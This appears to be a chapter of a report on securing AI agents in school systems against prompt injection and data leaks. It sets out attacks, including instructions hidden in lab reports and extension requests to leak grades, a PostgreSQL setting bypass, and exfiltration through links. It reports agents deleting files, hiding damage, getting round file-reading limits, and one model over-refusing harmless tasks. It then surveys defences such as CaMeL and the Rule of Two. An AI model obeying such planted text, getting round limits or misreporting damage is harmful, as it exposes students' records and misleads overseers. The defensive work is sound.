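| Human approval | Software that waits for a person's decision | Actions the person recognises as wrong | Actions she cannot judge or does not check | Her time, for every action |

Human approval comes last because software can guarantee only that the agent waits for a decision. The person who decides can still make mistakes, as a filter can.

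### An instructor agent that cannot write a query

ITAS, the tutoring system from Old Dominion University, is the best example of the stronger limits in a real course. When the instructor selects a lesson, ordinary code runs a fixed set of database queries in which only the lesson's identifier varies. The code formats the results as plain text, adds the lesson's learning objectives and video outline, and gives everything to the model with the instructor's question. The model has no database tool, so nothing a student writes can make it run another query. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides contrast this design with instructions in a prompt, which attackers can get around.

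The lesson identifier is a typed parameter, meaning its value must have a particular form, such as a whole number. As with the username in Feng and Baker-Robinson's exercise, this check would not be enough if the model chose the value, but in ITAS the instructor chooses the lesson.

The system also replaces students' identities with pseudonyms before their activity reaches the analytics database. The agent cannot open the separate store that links pseudonyms to names, so an attack on the agent cannot make it look up a student's name.

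Pseudonyms protect less when the data includes free text. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides acknowledge that a student's questions, errors and admissions of confusion can identify her. A student who mentions her night shifts at a hospital has probably identified herself to an instructor who teaches only a few people. The agent also receives each student's activity as a separate sequence, so the instructor could follow one pseudonym through a whole session. Group totals would protect students better but would hide many of the patterns that make the agent useful.

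The pilot involved five students and one instructor over one semester. The system recorded 10,628 events, most from the video player. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides report 334 chat turns, but the total in their table includes messages from both the students and the AI, so the students probably wrote about half.

Despite its limits, the agent was useful. It reported that several students had stopped watching one lecture about 42 minutes in, and that all the exercises covered material from before that point. The instructor then added exercises on the later material.

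This shows the design is feasible, but the pilot did not test its security. A reviewer can check in the code that the agent has no query tool, but only an attack test could show how easily a student's message distorts its answers. The design also makes the agent less flexible, since an instructor who wanted to compare two lessons would probably need a developer to write another query.

### Letting the database decide

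Some jobs involve too many different questions for fixed queries. The model then has to write its own SQL, and the database has to limit what that SQL can do.

A view is a saved query that works like a table. For an agent that serves advisers, a school could create a view with names and enrolments but no scores, then let the agent's account read only that view. A query for scores would fail, whether it came from an attack or from a mistake like those in Fei and Yang's access-control tests. But the view would still show every student to every adviser unless it also filtered rows by adviser.

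Row-level security can do that filtering. This rule for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets students see only their own grades:

`CREATE POLICY own_grades ON grades USING (student_id = current_setting('app.student_id')::int)`

Once an administrator turns on row-level security for the table, the database adds the condition in brackets to every query on it. The application sets `app.student_id` when the student logs in. If student 4117 then gets the model to request everyone's grades, the database returns only her own.

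An attacker could bypass this rule if the model can write arbitrary SQL. PostgreSQL lets ordinary accounts change settings such as `app.student_id`, even from inside a query that otherwise only reads data, so the attacker could have the model change the student ID and then query the grades. A safer rule would depend on the database login, which the model cannot change, but a university would then need a separate login for each student.

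Exemptions from row-level security are another common problem. PostgreSQL normally exempts the account that owns a table, so an agent that connects as the owner can read every row. Views usually run with their owner's rights, so if the same account owns the table and the view, queries through the view can bypass the table's row-level security. A school can test for both problems by logging in as an invented student, requesting every grade and checking whose grades come back.

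### Tokens and sandboxes

Scopes restrict the kinds of request an agent can make, but a Canvas token usually covers every course its user can open. A school can narrow this access with a gateway, a small program that holds the token and passes requests on to Canvas. When a teacher opens a course, the gateway accepts requests for that course and rejects all others. The model never handles the token and cannot choose the course. However, someone has to build and maintain the gateway, and a mistake in its checks could give the agent access to the other courses.

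An agent that writes programs needs a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and limits. ITAS uses one for students' code, with a separate workspace for each student and limits on the time and memory each program can use. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides do not mention a block on network access, which would matter more for an agent whose programs handle grades.

Even a perfect sandbox confines only the program. The program's output goes back into the model's context, and an agent that also has a messaging tool can send that output to someone.

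### Files that can be restored

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how AI coding agents damage or leak files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

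Across the incidents and attacks, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully repair the damage. In 68% of the cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Most of the failures did not involve an attacker. The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports, while prompt injection contributed to 21. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because people report dramatic losses more than small ones, and the victim of a leak may never discover it. But the counts do suggest that a school needs these limits even if it trusts its students.

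The reports also show why a limit should apply to the file and not to one way of opening it. Many coding agents have a built-in tool for reading files and a separate tool for running commands. When the built-in tool would not open a file, some agents read it with a command. The researchers found loopholes of this kind in 77 reports. Lists of forbidden commands had a similar weakness, because there are many ways to delete a file.

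Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, and the software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, people turned the sandbox off. A school could prevent some of these blocks by copying the data a class needs into the sandbox beforehand.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can make them permanent.

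Undoing changes does not protect secrets, because nobody can undo a leak. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens certain files. The user can answer once or set a lasting rule for that file or folder, and the rule applies whichever command the agent uses.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failed 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks but accepted it as normal in the other three. In one of those three, it saw that a setup script had overwritten the project's settings and decided that this was expected. The original files were still safe in all three because the user had not yet approved the changes.

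These results probably overstate how well the system works. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. The researchers also did not test whether people would have caught the three changes that Claude accepted, and a tired user who trusts the agent might well approve them.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced average permission requests per task from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex, using a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 requests and completed every task. The test software automatically approved every request, so these averages measure how often the system would interrupt people, not how well they would decide.

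All of this concerns coding agents, but an agent that reorganises course files could use the same approach. This would especially help with jobs that change dozens of courses at once, because a course designer could compare the old and new versions before students saw anything. However, YoloFS can restore only files. It cannot recall a message the agent has sent, and a student may see a changed grade before it is restored.

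### What an approver can judge

*From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor for Moodle that uses human approval well. The tutor generates quizzes and study materials from the teacher's own documents. Each item stays "unreviewed" until the teacher checks it, edits it if necessary and approves it. She can then export the questions to the course's question bank.

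The teacher is a good judge of the question because she can see all of it and knows the subject. She can review it when she has time, since no agent is waiting mid-task for her answer. If a planted document led the tutor to write a wrong question, she would have a reasonable chance of catching it.

The tutor's chatbot answers go straight to students without the same check, though students can open the source passages to verify them. Students can also generate personalised tests in the tutor's Quiz Center. Ostrowska and colleagues state that a teacher must approve every AI-generated quiz before students receive it, but do not explain how that would work for a test a student has just requested.

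Eighteen people tried the system, including 15 students and two instructors, and their ratings mostly covered its usefulness and accuracy. The researchers did not measure how many mistakes teachers catch or test whether an attacker could evade their review.

An agent's action is often harder for a teacher to judge than a quiz question. Suppose an agent asks her to approve a message to 12 students who scored below 70%. She can judge the tone by reading the message, but to confirm that those are the right 12 students she has to open the gradebook, which is the work she wanted the agent to do. The request also doesn't show her what else the agent has read, or whether a hidden instruction changed the list.

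Zhong and colleagues found the same problem with coding agents. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can do almost anything. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, which may overlap with those 31. Some of these users had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. This is evidence that approval fatigue causes damage, but it does not show what share of users give up on checking.

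A teacher might rush through 90 deadline changes because they take half an hour at 20 seconds each but only three minutes at two seconds each. On most days, nothing goes wrong when she does.

Approval requests should show the effect of the action, such as the student's name and the old and new deadlines. Ordinary software should produce this description from the tool call, because if the model writes it, an attacker who controls the model can make a harmful action sound harmless. Software could also group similar changes and pick out the unusual ones, so the teacher sees a single 40-day extension before the 89 two-day ones.

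A school should probably require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending messages or releasing grades. The agent can create a draft page without approval, because students cannot see it and the teacher can delete it.

### A permission table for a course assistant

The next table combines several of these limits for a hypothetical course assistant. The "open course" is the one on the teacher's screen. Software sets it, and the model cannot change it.

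| Tool | Student | Teacher | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search course files | Published files in her own courses | All files in the open course | No access |
| Read grades | Her own | Everyone's in the open course | Fixed reports of pass rates |
| Read submissions | Her own | Those in the open course | No access |
| Write feedback on a submission | No access | Goes only to the submission's author, after approval | No access |
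| Change a deadline | No access | One student and one assignment at a time, after approval | No access |

The administrator gets fewer rights through the assistant than the teacher does, although administrators usually have more. An administrator keeps the platform running and seldom needs to read a particular student's work. If she has to investigate a complaint, she can open the record without the assistant.

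Suppose a student hides an instruction in his lab report for the assistant to copy his classmates' grades into its feedback. The teacher then asks the assistant to comment on the report. The assistant is allowed to read the report, read the grades in the open course and draft feedback, so the attack breaks none of the rules in the table. The limit on recipients doesn't help, because the feedback goes to the report's author, who is the attacker. Only the teacher's approval protects the grades. She would notice a list of names and marks but might miss marks disguised as page references.

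The table fails here because it grants rights by role, and the teacher's role allows more than this task requires. A better version would remove the grade-reading tool whenever the assistant comments on submissions. Feedback sometimes needs to mention a student's progress, so software could add that student's earlier marks to the context. The assistant would then have no classmates' grades to reveal, as long as it started each report in a fresh session.

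The table works better against an attack through the database. Another student writes an instruction in the extension request form telling the assistant to give him two extra weeks. The teacher, who never allows more than three days, asks the assistant to go through the requests. Row-level security doesn't stop this, because she is supposed to read this row. But the approval request shows the old and new deadlines, so she can easily see that 14 days is too long.

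She could still miss it on a busy afternoon. Software could therefore reject any extension longer than three days, and she would make exceptions herself in the LMS. The student could then gain at most three days, even if she approved everything without looking.

He could also write an instruction telling the assistant to report that he has a doctor's note. None of the permissions in the table would prevent that, because they restrict the assistant's actions but do not ensure that its summaries are true. The teacher would have to open the request and look for the note.

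### Legal duties and official standards

In the United States, FERPA's regulations require schools to use reasonable methods to ensure that staff see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. The open-course rule comes closer to meeting this requirement than role-based access does, because it links access to what the teacher is doing.

The regulations allow a school to use physical or technical controls of its choice, or to rely on an administrative policy if the policy is effective. A policy depends on people knowing and following it, and an agent that has read a hostile instruction may do neither. Technical controls therefore matter more for agents than for staff.

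Businesses seem to have found policies easier to write than to enforce. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. Almost all (99.7%) had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, but only about 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time. Only 58% could automatically end an AI tool's access when a session finished. Delinea, which carried out the survey, sells identity security, so it benefits from making the gap look large. The survey covered businesses in general, so schools could be doing better or worse.

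In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. Products should let administrators set different permission levels for different users, and should resist "jailbreaking" by users who want prohibited material. The standards also refer to separate cyber security rules, under which people should have access only to accounts relevant to their roles.

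These are sensible requirements, but they suit a chatbot better than an agent. The security section does not mention tool calls or instructions hidden in files. Its seven expectations are unchanged from the department's earlier *Generative AI product safety expectations*, although products have gained many more tools since. The monitoring section requires student-facing products to log prompts and responses. After an attack, a school would also need to know which records the agent opened and what it changed.

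The course assistant in the table would meet the expectation on permission levels, even in the version that let a lab report expose the whole class's grades. A school buying an agent therefore needs to ask the supplier more specific questions, such as which account the agent uses, which tools remain available while it reads students' work, and what a teacher sees before she approves an action.

The department may soon check products itself. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the department published plans for a certification scheme, which it would run in-house and could make compulsory if too few companies take part. The plans cover AI tutoring tools and the management information systems that hold pupils' records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). Certification could spare each school from investigating every product alone. To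 be useful for agents, the scheme would have to test them while they read hostile files and hold a teacher's permissions.

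## Limits on where untrusted text may go

The lab-report attack gets past the course assistant's permissions because the teacher is allowed to take every step in it. The harm comes from combining the steps so that text from the report causes the assistant to put the grades in the message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about businesses, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

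Removing the grade-reading tool solves this one case. A more general fix is to track where data comes from and restrict what it may influence.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and ordinary software checks the labels before each action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data takes the strictest label among them, so a summary of nine trusted files and one untrusted post is untrusted.

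Microsoft's *Information-flow control* states two rules for using the labels: "untrusted data can never influence a consequential action", and data may go only to destinations that its confidentiality label allows.

Call the student who wrote the hostile lab report Omar, and let *R* be the set of people who may read something:

*R*(Omar's report) = {Omar, teacher}

*R*(class grades) = {teacher}

*R*(feedback based on both) = {Omar, teacher} ∩ {teacher} = {teacher}

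Software would block this feedback from reaching Omar, even if the model had disguised the marks as page references. Feedback based on the report alone could go to him.

Software cannot tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so it has to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant has opened the class's grades, only the teacher may see what it writes in that session, even a harmless comment on Omar's graph. The first rule blocks every consequential action once the assistant has read a single discussion post. Agents therefore need a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

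### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six patterns for more specialised agents, all based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

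The **action-selector** pattern is the strictest. The model picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result. If a student asks when the lab report is due, the model selects "show due date" and software displays the date. Because the model never reads the assignment, hostile text in it cannot affect the model, but the model also cannot explain the assignment to the student.

In **plan-then-execute**, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results. Suppose a teacher asks the model to send her co-teacher a summary of this week's posts. The model plans to read the posts and then message the co-teacher. A hostile post cannot add a third step, but it can still distort the summary.

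**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model, which may return only something simple such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the answers. If each model checks whether one student's extension request mentions illness, a hostile request can cause its own misclassification but has no effect on the others.

The **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, combines a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text with a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a variable, such as `$SUMMARY`, which the privileged model can send to a recipient without reading its contents. **Code-then-execute** takes this further by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance.

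**Context minimisation** deals with direct injection by having software remove the user's own words from the context once they are no longer needed. A student's question might become a database query, and the model would then write its answer from the result alone, so a false story in the question could not influence the answer's wording. This would suit an enrolment helpdesk better than a tutor, which has to respond to what the student wrote.

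One of the paper's ten case studies is an agent that writes SQL queries and analyses the results in Python, repeating both steps as needed. The attacker might be the user or someone whose text is in the database. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code, but no model reads the returned rows. If a registrar asked for a chart of withdrawals by programme, the code would treat an instruction hidden in a student's reason for leaving as ordinary data.

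The agent then cannot judge whether the data answer the question. If its query used an outdated programme code and found nothing, it would draw an empty chart, whereas an agent that read the result might notice and try again. An agent that cannot read the data also could not summarise the reasons for withdrawal, because a model would have to read them. The design does not block users' requests for forbidden records, so the database permissions are still necessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add a sandbox for the Python code but warn that data can still leak through the analysis itself.

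### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and measure its cost on recent models. If a teacher asks the agent to send the late-work policy, in brief, to everyone who missed the lab report, the privileged model might write this simplified program:

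```
missing = list_missing("Lab report 3")
policy = get_file("Late-work policy")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", policy)
for student in missing:
    send_message(student, summary)
```

The program is complete before anything opens the file, so a hostile sentence in the file could spoil the summary but not add a search for grades. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check rules before each tool call. One rule might allow messages based on a student's grades to go only to that student. But somebody has to write such rules, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any.

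Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program grants three extra days whenever a request mentions illness, a student who lies about being ill will get them.

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed with and without CaMeL. The first benchmark has 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and the second has 97 tasks involving office work, banking and travel.

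| Model | Maintenance, without | Maintenance, with | Office and other, without | Office and other, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Stronger models generally lost less, but not always. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the second benchmark, perhaps because it detected a security test. The tests used teams of agents, so the loss for a single agent could differ.

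Other researchers found that CaMeL left far more honest tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a test but completed only 29 of 97 honest tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and preserved 31.0% of honest tasks. It preserved none for three agents that handled shopping, daily life and the coding site GitHub. Both papers present competing systems, so the researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

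Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the program could not adapt to what it found. If a teacher tells an agent to read the extension requests and do whatever each one needs, no program can fully anticipate what the task will require. A fixed program can also continue with the wrong data. In some maintenance tasks, an agent that could not find the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the program used that data without detecting the substitution. In a school, a similar error might send a message to last year's class.

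CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the email. A university that linked a records agent to a messaging agent could have the same weakness.

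The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. But the attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the benchmark provides little evidence about more capable attackers.

CaMeL's interpreter has flaws too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one in how the interpreter tracks untrusted data. For example, a program might set `eligible` to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a student's note mentions an earlier extension. If the note doesn't mention one, `eligible` stays "yes". That value depends on what the student wrote, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted.

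### Rules inside the database

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) argues that the design patterns restrict agents to predefined queries, so developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This criticism is fair for ITAS, whose fixed queries cover one lesson at a time. It is less fair for the SQL-agent case, where the model writes its own queries but does not read the results.

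Their alternative is data-flow control, which lets the agent write any query and has the database check how rows combine to produce the answer. If row *a* joins with rows *b*₁ and *b*₂ to produce one result, the result's origin is

*a* × *b*₁ + *a* × *b*₂

Multiplication means that rows contributed together, and addition means that several combinations contributed. An administrator can set conditions on the contributing rows. For example, the database could withhold from the public any average based on fewer than three students. Ordinary access rights cannot express this rule, because it depends on how many rows go into the answer. Like any minimum group size, though, the rule would not stop the two queries that revealed Ana's mark.

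The paper also proposes a rule against prompt injection. Every row has a `sanitized` field, which is false until the text passes some check:

```
POLICY OVER T
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The database removes any result that depends on an unchecked row. Summers and colleagues call this rule conservative. It would probably block even a simple count of extension requests, although a count contains none of the students' words. The rule also depends on the check being accurate. If a filter decides which text is safe, any attack the filter misses is labeled trusted.

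In *Data Flow Control*, Summers and Wu (2026) measured almost no slowdown from their method on five database systems, so speed is not a serious obstacle. But the method does not yet cover queries that involve negation, and a question like "Who has not submitted?" can require one.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from queries to tool calls. In one example, a shopping agent may add a product to the basket only if the product number came from the user's order history. A school could similarly require the student number in a deadline change to come from that student's own request. When a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can then try again.

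On a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the agent completed 61% of tasks, 6.5 percentage points more than an agent with no defence, and no attack succeeded. With each of the nine other defences, including CaMeL, either agents completed far fewer tasks or many attacks succeeded. Stopping the agent at its first violation, instead of giving it an explanation and letting it continue, reduced completion by 36.2 points.

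The 0% result needs some qualification. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for each task with the help of hand-corrected examples. On another benchmark, some rules were so strict that one model completed fewer tasks. Some documents also contained both the attack and information the agent needed, so the researchers used an LLM as a filter to look for instructions in them. An extension request is this kind of document because the agent has to read it to do its job.

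### A grader that returns only numbers

Grading suits strict separation better, because the model can do most of it without choosing any actions. A lab report might, for example, earn up to 4 marks for method, 4 for analysis and 2 for presentation.

1. Ordinary code picks one report and records the student and the assignment.
2. It opens a fresh session with a model that has no tools or memory, and supplies only the rubric and that report.
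3. The model returns three whole numbers. If it returns anything else, or a number is out of range, the code sends the report to the teacher.
4. The code adds up the numbers and writes the total next to the student it recorded in step 1.

If Omar's report contains a request for his classmates' grades, the model cannot supply them, because it has no grades in its context and no way to look them up. Even if it had them, it could not pass them on, because it can produce only 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 different outputs. The report also cannot change anyone else's mark, because the model does not choose where the total goes.

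But Omar can still cheat with a hidden instruction or a set of fabricated examples, which might raise his scores from the 2, 2 and 1 his report deserves to 4, 4 and 2. The code would accept these scores because an excellent report could earn them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about software that screens CVs with one isolated model for each candidate, where a candidate cannot use a hostile CV to discredit rivals but can still use it to raise their own ranking.

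Random spot checks are likely to miss this kind of cheating when only a few students do it. If three students in a class of 300 cheat this way and the teacher re-marks 30 reports at random, she has about a 27% chance of picking at least one of the three. She would probably do better to check reports that score far above the student's earlier work.

Students also lose written feedback. The isolated model could write a comment as well, as long as code sends it only to the report's author and no other agent reads it later. Checking for copied work requires comparing reports, but ordinary text-matching software can do that without an LLM.

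### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that does not involve tracking individual pieces of data. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the lethal trifecta, because it covers an agent that changes a deadline without sending any data out.

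Most of what students write is both untrusted and private, so an agent that reads their work already has two of the properties and should act only with approval. An agent that reads only staff-written files and records could post announcements without approval. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open the gradebook, as long as it permanently lost the ability to communicate in between.

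The test can be too strict or too lenient. Under a literal reading, the isolated grader has all three properties, because it reads a hostile report, the report is a private record, and the grader's numbers change the gradebook. Yet the worst it can do is give that report the wrong mark. An agent without access to private data would pass the test even if a hostile web page could make it post a false exam date. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most severe consequences and says it does not prevent misinformation or help when users approve actions blindly.

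Communication also includes the web addresses an agent writes. Loading an image from such an address can leak data, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that clicking a link can do the same. An email can carry data in invisible characters, which a teacher would not see when approving it.

A school's software can refuse to load images from addresses the model wrote, strip invisible characters, and allow only links that already appear in approved course files. Meta suggests a similar limit for an AI travel agent. It may visit addresses that trusted sources return, but not ones it constructs. Approving the university's whole web domain would be riskier if students can host pages there and see who visits them. Software should also set the recipient of every message and comment, including those inside the LMS.

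### What a school can ask a supplier

Some teachers will find these limits frustrating, because an agent that cannot change its plan is much less useful for messy tasks. Newer designs may reduce this loss of usefulness. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) performed about as well as an unprotected agent on one benchmark, although the test assumed that the user approved every disclosure. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports completion rates comparable to CaMeL's for a design that does not split the agent into a planner and an executor. A supplier could also offer a flexible agent for files that only staff can edit and a stricter one for students' work.

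The engineering effort is considerable, because developers have to describe in advance what each tool returns, label every source and write the rules. Summers, Mohammed and Wu expect that large organisations could have thousands of rules, and list the interactions between them as an open problem. Suppliers can now start from existing software. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES labels content and carries the labels through tool calls automatically. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the research paper behind it, reports a "modest loss in utility". None of these benchmarks tested education software.

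Most schools buy their agents and cannot redesign them, but they can ask how they work. Microsoft says that most agents in use rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted items, so a general assurance of protection against prompt injection is not very informative. These questions are more specific:

| Question | A good answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent reads a student's text, what can it do without approval? | A short list that software enforces | "We tell the model to ignore instructions in documents" |
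| Can that text change which tools the agent calls? | No, because the plan is fixed or a separate model reads the text | "Our model is very good at spotting attacks" |
| What can the grader return, and who chooses whose mark changes? | Numbers within a range; code chooses the student | The model writes to the gradebook |
| Who chooses recipients, and can replies include new links or images? | Software chooses recipients and removes unapproved addresses | The model does, within the teacher's permissions |
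| If one agent passes work to another, does the second know which text is untrusted? | Yes, data travels separately from instructions | The agents write to each other in ordinary prose |
| Can we switch off individual tools? | Yes, for each role and task | Only the whole agent |
| How many attacks succeeded in tests, and how many honest tasks failed? | Both figures, with the protections on and attackers who could adapt | A block rate alone |

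The school can test some of the supplier's answers in a practice course with invented students. A staff member could hide a harmless request in one submission, for example to add a particular word to another student's feedback, and then ask the agent to mark the class. If the word appears in that feedback, the supplier has not kept the submissions separate. Its absence is weaker evidence that they are separate, because the model may just not have followed the request.

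If the supplier cannot answer, the school can still use the product's settings to apply the Rule of Two. It might let the agent summarise discussions but turn off messaging and editing, or let it send reminders but stop it from reading anything students have written.
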